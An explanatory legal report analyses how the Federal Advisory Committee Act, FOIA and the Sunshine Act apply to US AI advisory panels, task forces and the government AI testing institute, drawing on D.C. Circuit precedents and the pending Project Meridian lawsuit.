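# Whether AI safety advisory bodies and institutes should fall under open meeting and records laws

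## The bodies in question and what open meeting and records laws require

Open meeting laws require official bodies to deliberate in public, and open records laws give people a right to see government records. The main American laws date from the 1960s and 1970s, long before any government tested an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments now take advice on AI risk from panels of outside experts, and public offices test new models for dangerous abilities. Some people want open meeting and records laws to cover all of these bodies. Others would exempt them, mainly to protect national security and company secrets. Still others take a middle position and would base each body's duties on what it does.

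The dispute matters more than it did a few years ago because these bodies now work close to the point when companies release models. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful AI systems. It asks developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to give the federal government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs the benchmark tests that determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the benchmarking process is classified.

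The civilian side has become less open too. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department office that assesses new AI models, has stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials told the reporter that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. The White House confirmed in the same story that Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside advisers.

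### Four kinds of body

PCAST and CAISI both help the government judge AI risk, but American law treats them differently. PCAST is an advisory committee, meaning a group that includes people from outside government and that officials set up or use to get collective advice. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to study AI and national defense. It also advised the government from the outside, had 15 appointed members, and had to report to the President and Congress.

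A task force made up only of officials can look similar. In October 2026, Trump announced one called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. All of them already work for the government. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

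CAISSI is an AI safety institute, meaning a government office whose own staff test AI models and study their risks. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

Consortia are harder to classify because companies join a government office in shared work that may or may not include giving advice. A current example is the software vulnerability clearinghouse in the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The government works with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm software flaws and get patches distributed. This work is mostly operational, but the legal analysis would change if the companies started telling officials what policy to adopt, which could easily happen.

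The Super Intelligence Force plans to reach out to AI companies, consumer groups and religious organizations. If it went beyond separate conversations and convened a standing group of executives for joint advice, that group might itself count as an advisory committee, even though the task force does not.

CAISSI has had three names in about three years, which makes its paper trail confusing. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 Trump ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By mid-October news agencies were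 calling the office CAISSI. The name changes do not affect which open government laws apply. That depends on who sits on a body, what it does and where it belongs in the government.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, and it is now chapter 10 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. Congress found that outside advisers are often useful. It also wanted officials to keep the number of committees to the minimum necessary, and the public to know who sits on them, what they do and what they cost.

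Under FACA, a panel, commission, task force "or other similar group" counts as an advisory committee, whatever its name, if a statute, the President or an agency established or "utilized" it to get advice or recommendations for the President or for federal agencies or officers. The definition also extends to subcommittees. The breadth of this definition has led to uncertainty and litigation, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States guide *Federal Advisory Committee Act*.

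Congress excluded some groups from FACA. The most relevant exclusion here covers any group composed wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers or employees. It applies to the Super Intelligence Force based on the group's announced membership, but adding one outside member would end the exclusion. FACA also excludes committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, though they have their own rules.

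FACA's security exemptions are narrower than one might expect. The law does not apply to committees that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve establishes or uses. A committee of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is exempt only if the director determines that it cannot comply for reasons of national security. Clayton, who holds that post, could therefore exempt a panel of outside AI experts serving the office by making that determination. The NSA is not listed separately. Congress can also exempt a particular committee in the statute that creates it.

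For a committee that FACA does cover, the duties begin before the first meeting.

**Creation and charter.** A statute or the President must authorize the committee, or an agency head must consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal committees, and determine on the record that the committee is in the public interest. The committee may not meet or act until it has a charter on file. The charter sets out the committee's objectives, duties and expected costs, the official it reports to, and how often it will meet. Most committees lapse after two years unless the President or an official renews them. In 2023, for instance, President Biden continued PCAST and other committees until September 30, 2025.

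FACA requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee is to perform. It also requires provisions to stop the appointing official, or any special interest, from inappropriately influencing the advice. Congress addressed these requirements first to its own committees when they write legislation, then told the President and agency heads to follow them "to the extent they are applicable". FACA sets no quota for industry members and no test for deciding which points of view count, so an AI panel could include many company executives and still arguably be balanced.

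The government must publish timely notice of each advisory committee meeting in the *Federal Register*, its daily journal, unless the President decides otherwise for reasons of national security. Regulations require at least 15 days' notice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains. An agency can give less in exceptional circumstances if it includes its reasons in the notice.

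Every meeting is open by default. Members of the public may attend, speak, or file written statements, subject to reasonable rules. A federal officer must be present and can adjourn the meeting.

Anyone must be able to inspect the committee's working papers, drafts, studies, agendas and minutes, without a formal request, for as long as the committee exists. This includes documents that other people prepared for it. The minutes must record who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, and the chair must certify them. The exemptions in the records law still apply, so classified papers given to the committee do not have to be released.

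When a presidential committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate must also, within a year, send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction. Commentators on AI panels could give more attention to this requirement, which will apply to PCAST's report on AI risks if PCAST submits it publicly.

FACA also allows a committee to close part of a meeting, but only if the President or the head of the agency it advises determines in writing, with reasons, that the part falls under one of ten grounds taken from the Government in the Sunshine Act. The committee must still give notice and keep minutes, and it must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year.

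One example is the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the outside panel that advises the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute. A Federal Register notice announced its meeting of June 16 and 17, 2026. On the first morning, the members met NIST's leaders in private for two hours to discuss organizational policy, budgets and priorities among programs. A Commerce Department official had formally determined that premature disclosure would be likely to "significantly frustrate" actions the agency might propose. The schedule then allowed up to seven and a half hours of open sessions over the two days, with about half an hour for public comment, at roughly three to five minutes a speaker.

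That is a fairly modest closure, and it suggests that FACA lets advisers discuss some matters in private. But the notice also shows how limited public access can be. People who wanted to watch had to register in advance and travel to Rockville, Maryland, because only committee members could join by video. The notice went on public inspection on June 4, twelve days before the meeting, and it gives no reason for missing the 15-day rule.

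### The Freedom of Information Act

FACA requires a committee to publish material as it works, while the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) mostly provides for the release of existing records when someone asks for them. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the two laws to the two faces of the Roman god Janus, with FOIA looking backward and FACA forward, and held that the commission had to comply with both.

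FOIA (5 U.S.C. § 552) applies to every federal "agency", which includes executive departments, military departments, government corporations, independent regulators and any "other establishment in the executive branch", but not Congress or the courts. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, an executive department, so the public can request its test reports, emails and agreements with companies, regardless of whether it gives advice, runs tests or does something else.

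The definition also includes the Executive Office of the President, but courts apply FOIA to a unit there only if it has substantial independent authority. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October, citing the news site The Information, that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. FOIA would still cover papers that CAISSI holds in the Commerce Department, but it might not cover new papers that those officials write in the White House, depending on which office they join.

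Anyone can make a request, and the person need not give a reason. The request must describe the records reasonably well and follow the agency's published rules. From there the steps are these:

1. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply and to tell the requester why. In unusual circumstances, such as a very large search or a need to consult another agency, it can normally take up to ten working days more.
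2. If the agency refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to its head, who has another 20 working days to decide.
3. If the appeal fails, or if the agency misses its deadline, the requester can sue in a federal district court. The judge considers the matter afresh and may read the disputed records in private. The agency has to justify withholding them.

The 20-day limit covers only the agency's decision on a request. The agency must then hand over the records "promptly", and a court can give it more time if it shows exceptional circumstances and due diligence. Someone whose main work is informing the public can ask for faster treatment where there is an urgent need to report on government activity. A journalist asking about a model due for release next month could use this provision, but an agency that grants faster treatment need only process the request "as soon as practicable".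 With a 30-day testing window, an agency could easily meet every deadline and still answer after the model is released.

An agency may withhold material under nine exemptions:

1. Properly classified information about national defense or foreign policy.
2. Matters that relate solely to an agency's internal personnel rules and practices.
3. Information that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure.
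4. Trade secrets, and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person or company.
5. Internal government memos and letters that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain, including deliberations less than 25 years old.
6. Personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy.
7. Law enforcement records whose release could cause one of six listed harms, such as interfering with proceedings or exposing a confidential source.
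8. Reports on the examination or condition of banks and other financial institutions, for the agencies that supervise them.
9. Geological and geophysical data about wells.

An AI institute would likely rely most on FOIA's first, fourth and fifth exemptions, since its files would contain security findings, company data and staff drafts. The exemptions apply to information, document by document and often line by line, so none of them exempts the institute as a whole.

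Two further rules limit the use of exemptions. An agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or if the law forbids disclosure. It must also release any "reasonably segregable" portion of a record after removing the exempt parts. It must mark how much it deleted and under which exemption, unless the marking would itself do harm. In a 40-page evaluation, for example, six pages might describe a working method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack, and three more might describe the developer's unpublished architecture. If those nine pages are exempt, the agency must still consider the other 31, and it can withhold them only if they are also exempt or too entangled with the exempt material to separate.

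FOIA also requires an agency to post a record online once it has released it, if people have requested the record three or more times or the agency expects more requests for much the same thing. Persistent requesters could use this rule to get some of CAISI's reports back onto a public website, but only reports that the center has agreed to release or that a court has ordered it to release.

### The Government in the Sunshine Act

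CAISI's records are therefore open to request, but the federal open meeting law for agencies, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 (the Sunshine Act, 5 U.S.C. § 552b), does not apply to its meetings. The Act covers only agencies "headed by a collegial body" of two or more members, most of whom the President has appointed to that position with the Senate's consent, and any subdivision authorized to act for such an agency. ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act* counts about 50 agencies that meet this test. They include the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission.

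The Digital Media Law Project's *Access to Federal Agency Meetings* explains that the Act applies to the Federal Communications Commission because several heads run it together, but not to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has only one.

The reason is that the Sunshine Act counts as a meeting only deliberations that conduct or settle an agency's business and involve enough members to act for it. The public can watch a five-member commission deliberate and vote, but a single director decides alone, perhaps after hearing from staff, so there is no vote to observe. CAISSI has one director's post (vacant in November 2026, with the head of NIST filling in) and belongs to a department led by one secretary. Its staff can meet to discuss a model's test results without coming under the Act, as can staff at a covered commission unless they have authority to act for it.

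The Super Intelligence Force falls outside for a different reason. Several of its members hold Senate-confirmed posts, but the Senate did not confirm them to seats on the task force.

Where the Act applies, the agency must normally announce each meeting a week ahead. It can close a meeting only if a majority of all its members vote on the record to do so and its chief legal officer certifies that the law allows it. It must keep a full transcript or recording of most closed meetings. If Congress put AI testing under a commission of several Senate-confirmed members, these rules would apply unless Congress wrote an exception.

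The Act also matters to AI advisory committees because FACA borrows its ten grounds for closing a meeting. Most of these match FOIA exemptions, such as those for classified matters, trade secrets and personal privacy, but none corresponds to FOIA's fifth exemption, for internal deliberation. The nearest ground, which NIST used, applies only when disclosure would be likely to significantly obstruct an action the agency is proposing. A committee therefore cannot close a meeting just because its members would speak more freely in private. Staff at an institute can meet in private and, in many cases, withhold their drafts afterwards.

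### Which law applies to which body

An institute like CAISI can be required to release its records but not to open its meetings, while the outside panel that advises its parent institute must do both. An official who wants privacy therefore has some reason to bring work in-house or to consult companies one at a time. The table gives the usual rule for each kind of body, though a particular statute can change it.

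| Kind of body | AI example | FACA | FOIA | Sunshine Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee with outside members | PCAST | Applies: charter, balance, notice, open meetings and published papers | Exemptions limit what the committee must publish; the agency responsible for its records handles requests | Does not apply to a purely advisory panel |
| Task force made up only of officials | Super Intelligence Force | Does not apply while every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal officer or employee | Uncertain for a White House group; members' own departments must answer requests for records they hold | Does not apply: no Senate-confirmed seats on the task force |
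| Institute staffed by civil servants | CAISSI | Does not apply to staff; would normally apply to an outside panel that the institute set up for advice | Applies: records on request, subject to the nine exemptions | Does not apply: one director |
| Consortium joined by companies | Vulnerability clearinghouse under the June 2026 order | Applies only if officials set up or use the group for collective advice | Applies to records the agency holds, generally not to files the companies keep for themselves | Does not apply: no collegial, Senate-confirmed head |

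## How courts decide whether an advisory panel must meet in public

FACA clearly covers chartered panels of outside experts and excludes staff meetings. Cases are harder when officials played only a partial role in creating a group, or when outsiders took part without clearly being members. FACA sets no penalty for a breach, so most of the law on these questions comes from lawsuits by private groups. They usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge unlawful agency action, and the Mandamus Act, which lets a court order an official to perform a clear duty. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal trial court in Washington, has made most of the important rulings.

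### Committees that the government merely uses

*Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989) concerned a committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for American lawyers. For decades the Justice Department had sent the committee the names of possible federal judges, and the committee had investigated them in confidence and rated their fitness. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, sued to attend the committee's meetings and see its records, and Public Citizen, a consumer organization, joined the case. FACA covers groups that officials either establish or utilize. The government had not established the ABA committee, but it did "utilize" the committee in the everyday sense of the word.

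The Supreme Court held that FACA did not apply. The majority reasoned that "utilized", read literally, would cover almost any organization that the President asked for advice. The NAACP, for example, would need a charter, a federal official at its meetings and detailed minutes if the President wanted its views on nominees to a civil rights agency. The majority did not believe Congress had meant that. It read the legislative history as showing a narrower aim, to cover committees that semi-public organizations such as the National Academy of Sciences set up for agencies. It also wanted to avoid deciding whether Congress may regulate how a President takes advice on choosing judges. Three justices thought the text did cover the ABA committee, and would have held FACA unconstitutional as applied to it.

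The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020) points out that the majority itself called the matter "a close question". Lower courts still based a demanding test on the majority's ruling. Since 1994 the D.C. Circuit has held that an agency "utilizes" a committee only if it exercises something like actual management or control over the committee, so relying heavily on the committee's advice is not enough.

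This test has been especially useful to agencies that work through contractors. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the Food and Drug Administration had hired a federation of scientific societies, which convened an expert panel. The D.C. Circuit held that FACA did not cover the panel. It reached the same result in *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), about a panel that a contractor had assembled to review the Environmental Protection Agency's work on benzene. An agency that wanted outside experts to review its AI tests in private could therefore pay a contractor to choose the experts and run the panel. But the contractor would have to actually choose the experts and run the panel, which is the central issue in a military AI case discussed below.

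### Who counts as an official

*Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993) tested FACA's exclusion for groups made up only of federal officials. President Clinton set up a task force on health care reform, made Hillary Clinton its chair and filled the other seats with Cabinet secretaries and senior aides. The association argued that the First Lady was not a federal official, so the task force had an outside member and had to meet in public.

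The D.C. Circuit disagreed and treated Hillary Clinton as a federal officer or employee under FACA, so the task force stayed closed. Congress had authorized staff to help a President's spouse when the spouse assists with the President's duties, and the judges took this as a sign that Congress regarded the spouse as close to an official. They also thought the other reading raised a serious constitutional problem, because it would let Congress interfere with confidential advice from the President's closest associates.

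The second half of the ruling has mattered more for later cases. Beneath the task force was a working group of several hundred people. Most were permanent federal employees, but some were temporary staff or outside consultants. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether FACA covered this group and sent the matter back to the trial court for more facts. In doing so, it set out what the trial court should look for:

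- **A real group.** FACA applies when officials seek advice from a group as a group, and not when they collect the views of individuals. The group should have an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose.
- **Real membership.** A consultant who attends now and then does not become a member. A consultant whose role is functionally indistinguishable from that of the members does, whatever the consultant's title.

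Officials can avoid the open-meeting requirement under the first point by holding "listening sessions", where different company executives attend each time and give their own opinions without being asked to agree. An agency can hear from every major AI developer this way in one afternoon. It misses any benefit of having them debate a common recommendation, but for many purposes that loss is probably small.

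### Outsiders without a vote

Courts soon narrowed the idea that a consultant could become a member by acting like one. In 2001 President George W. Bush set up a group under Vice President Cheney to develop a national energy policy. Every formal member was a federal official. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, and the Sierra Club, an environmental organization, alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they had become members in fact.

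After the case went to the Supreme Court and back, the full D.C. Circuit ordered the trial court to dismiss it. Under *In re Cheney* (2005), a committee counts as consisting wholly of federal officials if the President has given no outsider a vote in its decisions or, where it works by consensus, a veto over them. The judges reasoned that Congress could not have meant attendance or participation alone to make someone a member. An outsider might speak at length and influence everyone present, but so might an aide who accompanies a senator to a committee hearing, and no one would call the aide a committee member. The judges again wanted to avoid a clash with the President's constitutional power to seek advice.

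This is probably the broadest way for outsiders to advise officials in private. FACA does not apply to an official task force as long as only officials decide, even if executives attend every meeting and much of the draft language they bring is adopted. The rule also makes cases difficult for plaintiffs, because the evidence about who had a vote is usually in government files. In *Cheney*, the judges relied on sworn statements from a member of the vice president's staff.

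The Barr court pointed out, however, that *Cheney* interprets only FACA's own exclusion for federal officials, which depends on who the members are. A separate statute, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, exempts certain meetings held "exclusively between" federal officials and elected state, local or tribal officers. That exemption depends on who takes part in the meeting, so a meeting can lose it if outsiders merely speak. An AI panel of federal officials and state governors would therefore have to be much more careful about inviting companies than a panel of federal officials alone.

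### Subgroups that report to the parent committee

The fourth route involves committees that FACA does cover. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a Drone Advisory Committee with many industry members. The committee met in public, but smaller subgroups did much of the preparatory work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy organization that also sued the NSCAI, wanted the subgroups' records.

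In *EPIC v. Drone Advisory Committee* (2021), the D.C. Circuit held that the committee's subgroups were not themselves advisory committees under FACA, and that the committee did not have to publish subgroup papers that had never reached it. EPIC had a seemingly good textual argument, since FACA's definition of an advisory committee includes "any subcommittee or other subgroup". But the judges read those words together with the rest of the definition, which requires that officials establish or utilize the group to get advice for the President or for a federal agency or officer. The subgroups advised the parent committee, which then advised the FAA.

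A covered panel can hold its substantive debate in a private subgroup and bring a nearly finished text to a public session. Under General Services Administration rules, however, the open meeting rules also apply to the subgroup if the parent committee adopts its recommendations without further deliberation or if it reports directly to an agency. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether the parent committee deliberated briefly or not at all.

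### What courts order, and when

*NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund v. Barr* is the best recent example of what a successful plaintiff can get. In January 2020, Attorney General William Barr set up a commission to recommend improvements in policing. All 18 commissioners were current or former law enforcement officials. The memo creating the commission called for a diversity of perspectives and stated that the commission was not intended to be subject to FACA. The commission began its hearings in late February and held them on 29 more days by the end of May, without publishing notice in the *Federal Register*.

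The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, sued on April 30. The government barely defended the commission's conduct and argued mainly that FACA did not apply, because the commissioners were all federal, state or local officials and so came under the Unfunded Mandates exemption. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the exemption covers meetings about running existing programs that different levels of government share, while the commission had a mandate to rethink policing in general. Second, more than twenty outsiders had testified, many of them asking and answering questions, at nearly every meeting.

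The opinion's treatment of standing, the injury a plaintiff must show in order to sue, also matters for AI panels. A person who is denied access to a committee's meetings and papers has standing on that ground alone. Standing to challenge a committee's membership is harder to show. The court called that question "the closest call" and decided it for the Legal Defense Fund partly because the group had written to Barr asking for commissioners with other backgrounds and had received no answer on that point.

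The other part concerns whether courts can enforce the "fairly balanced" requirement, and judges disagree about it. In a 1989 case about a food safety committee, one D.C. Circuit judge thought courts had no principled way to decide which of countless viewpoints deserve a seat. The second thought courts could infer viewpoints from people's jobs, since industry employees would tend to represent industry. The third also reviewed the committee's balance, but found that a highly technical committee could be balanced without any consumer advocates. Several trial judges have since followed the first view. The Barr court counted the second and third judges as a majority, and held that courts can enforce the requirement at least in extreme cases, such as a deliberate effort to leave out every competing view.

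The court ordered the commission to stop work and not to release a report until it had a charter, a responsible federal officer, public notice of its meetings and a balanced membership. This is a strong remedy, but the ruling came in October 2020, five months after the suit and less than four weeks before the report was due. By then the commission had probably finished most of its work. The Justice Department published the report in December anyway, with a court-ordered notice that the commission had violated FACA.

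Courts can also act after a committee has disbanded. The Barr opinion collects the precedents. In *Byrd*, the D.C. Circuit let the plaintiff sue even though the panel no longer existed and he already had its papers, because a declaration that the agency broke the law would give him "ammunition" against the panel's findings in later proceedings. In a 1994 case over a forest policy team, a trial court found several violations but issued only a declaration. The Eleventh Circuit went further that year and upheld an order that barred the government from using an unlawful committee's report on whether a fish was endangered. Such orders can hurt an agency because they take away what it wanted from the committee, and judges do not grant them routinely.

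The litigation over the Energy Department's Climate Working Group shows the timing problem more clearly. Energy Secretary Christopher Wright picked five researchers, all known for doubting mainstream conclusions about climate change, to write a report in private. The department published it in July 2025. That month, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) drew on the report in proposing to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal foundation for much American climate regulation. On August 12, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued both agencies, their heads and the group itself in federal court in Massachusetts (*Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief*, 2025).

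The Energy Department dissolved the group in September. In January 2026 the judge ruled that the department had violated FACA. By then there were no meetings left to open to the public, and the report had been in circulation for six months. The EPA completed the repeal in February but said it was not relying on the report. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed to that decision, because climate scientists had also attacked the report in detail and the agency had legal arguments for repeal that did not depend on climate science.

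Based on these cases, FACA suits seem better at discrediting a report than at opening the meetings that produced it. Plaintiffs in both cases waited about five months for a ruling that FACA had been violated, which is quick for federal litigation. The *Cheney* plaintiffs fought for about four years and lost. A committee with a permanent role, such as a standing panel on model testing, would still have many meetings left after a ruling, but a short study would not.

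### Project Meridian

A pending case that directly concerns AI will test both the contractor route and the speed of the courts. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies that the American military will need. He put it under Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The three leaders he named are former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, Elon Musk, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. McQue and Bowman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that Anduril and Musk's company SpaceX could benefit from the study's recommendations about autonomous weapons.

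Three watchdog groups sued the Pentagon on November 2 over its Project Meridian Advisory Committee: Public Citizen, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), and Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). They say that 19 of the committee's 21 members work in the private sector, according to *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee* (Obis, 2026). The members include the chief executive of Axon, a board member of the defense contractor Parsons, and Safra Catz, the executive vice chair of Oracle's board. SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026, and Anduril has secured about $25 billion.

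The panel met in private on the day of the announcement and again on October 1. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the Department skipped nearly every step FACA requires. The plaintiffs say it published no notice of the panel's creation, disclosed no charter, gave no written reason for closing the meetings and excluded the public. They also say that they see no sign the panel is keeping records and that Hegseth's memo has no provisions on conflicts of interest. They argue that the panel's membership is unbalanced because no member would represent concerns about the public risks and costs of relying on AI in military action.

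The Department responds that this is a contractor's study. MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs federally funded research centers, is managing the project and will write the final report. Before the suit, a spokesperson told NPR that MITRE is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applies safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, told Obis that the Department is trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", but that Hegseth's memo describes something else.

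The argument has some support in *Food Chemical News* and *Byrd*. If MITRE had chosen the experts, organized their work and merely delivered a report, those precedents would strongly favor the Department. But the public facts are that Hegseth announced the project, set its task and deadline, and named its leaders, and that a senior Pentagon official oversees it. That resembles a committee that an agency "established", and if it is one, the narrow reading of "utilized" does not matter. The Department's strongest point is MITRE's control over the final text. A court would want to know who picked the other 18 members, and whether MITRE could reject a recommendation that Musk and Luckey wanted.

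The Department also declined to tell NPR whether Musk and Luckey are serving as contractors or as special government employees, a category of temporary federal appointment. Special government employee status would not obviously exempt the panel from FACA, because the law's exclusion covers only full-time and permanent part-time employees, and agencies regularly give temporary appointments to members of ordinary advisory committees. The panel's military subject matter does not exempt it either. The Defense Department is not among the bodies that FACA exempts for security reasons, although it could close sessions on classified matters.

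The plaintiffs seem to have prepared with the Barr ruling in mind. Shortly before they sued, POGO wrote to Hegseth and Michael asking for a seat on the panel and received no reply. The complaint also describes at length the expertise of POGO's defense budget analyst. This approach closely follows what the Legal Defense Fund did in 2020, and it should help POGO show that the panel's lack of balance injured it.

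The groups want the court to cancel Hegseth's memo, halt the panel's work until it complies with FACA, and stop the Pentagon from acting on its recommendations. Project Meridian must report by January 28, 2027, 87 days after the complaint. At the pace of the Barr case, a ruling would come in early April, after that deadline. The groups therefore filed a motion on November 16 asking the court to halt the panel and order the Department to preserve its records, according to POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*. No ruling on the motion had been reported by early December. The request to preserve records may prove the most useful, because a court can order disclosure after the panel has disbanded, but only of records that still exist.

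### Applying the tests to the Super Intelligence Force

Emil Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. He leads it with Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. FACA can still apply to a group that the President creates without a statute, but this one falls outside the law because its announced members are all officials.

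According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The window closes on February 12, 2027. The charter is the task force's own founding document, and adopting it does not make the group a FACA committee.

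Under *Cheney*, the task force could invite the heads of AI companies to every meeting and still keep the public out, as long as the executives had no vote or veto. Some of the task force's work also falls outside FACA because it is not advice, such as the system Michael is to build for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government.

The working groups are less certain. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run one on the accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September, a pledge the President has called "morally binding". Both leaders are officials, but it is unclear who else will sit on the group. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that the task force is to put the accord into practice alongside six leading AI developers. There are several ways to do that, with different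 legal results:

| How the companies take part | Likely result under FACA |
|---|---|
| Officials meet each developer separately | Not covered: individual views, as in *Clinton* |
| Developers attend the working group, but only officials decide | Not covered, under *Cheney* |
| Developers hold seats with a vote or a veto and recommend policy together | Probably covered |
| Developers form their own body, which officials then consult | Probably not covered, under *Public Citizen*, unless officials manage or control it |

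If company representatives had votes, the White House might argue that the working group is only a subgroup, like those in the drone case. That argument looks weak because the drone subgroups advised an advisory committee, while the working group would advise a task force of federal officers, and FACA covers advice to federal officers. The health care working group in *Clinton* also reported to a task force of officials, and the D.C. Circuit did not think that this alone exempted it from FACA.

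The case in the last row of the table could arise. Daws reported that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. If the companies created it, chose its members and paid for it, it would have much in common with the ABA committee of 1989. It could meet in private, write binding standards for its own members and give the government its views without a charter or public notice. Its case for being exempt would be much weaker if an official appointed its board or set its agenda.

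### Applying the tests to PCAST

PCAST is the easier case. President Trump established it by Executive Order 14177 to advise the President, as The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) sets out, and most of its members come from outside the government. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) dates the first appointments to March 25. Most of the appointees are technology executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. None of the private routes takes the council as a whole outside FACA, because the President established it, it gives advice as a group, and the executives are full members.

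According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force agreed at its October meeting to commission a report from PCAST on three areas of AI risk. The council is to assess cyberattacks and threats to vital infrastructure; biological risks and technology that has both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The outsiders on PCAST normally may not deliberate in private, although the officials who commissioned the report may.

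It is unclear whether PCAST has given notice of any open session on the subject. Even if it complies fully, the public might not learn much. The council could close the parts of its meetings on classified cyber or biological threats. It could also have a subgroup do the drafting, which the drone ruling allows in private as long as the full council properly deliberates on the result. The public might then see only one session, on a nearly finished text.

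The council's membership matters most in the third area of the report, because "accountability" presumably includes what AI companies should have to answer for, and some members run such companies. A challenger could cite the judge in the food safety case who inferred people's viewpoints from their employment. The government would cite the judge who thought a technical committee could do without consumer advocates. That reasoning is fair for securing a power grid but much weaker for deciding who should be liable when a model causes harm. PCAST also looks less extreme than Barr's commission, where every member came from one side of the subject, because PCAST includes at least one academic physicist.

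A safety organization or consumer group that wanted to bring this challenge would do well to ask for a seat in writing first and keep a copy of the letter. It would also have to act quickly, because a suit filed in early December 2026 that moved as fast as Barr's would bring a ruling in May 2027, three months after the task force's window closes.

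## The dispute over the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

The Project Meridian suit may produce a ruling on an AI panel in 2027, but one similar case has already concluded. In 2019 EPIC, the privacy organization that later lost the drone case, sued the NSCAI for access to its meetings and records. EPIC won both main rulings, and the commission began meeting in public about seven months before it voted on its final report.

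### The commission and its members

Congress created the NSCAI in the defense authorization act for 2019, which became law on August 13, 2018, and asked it to review advances in AI and recommend how the United States could use them to meet its national security and defense needs. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) quotes the full list of subjects, which includes foreign investment, worker training, ethics, and the risks of military AI under the law of armed conflict. The commission had up to $10 million of Defense Department money and a staff of about 20. Its reports had to be public, though they could include a classified annex.

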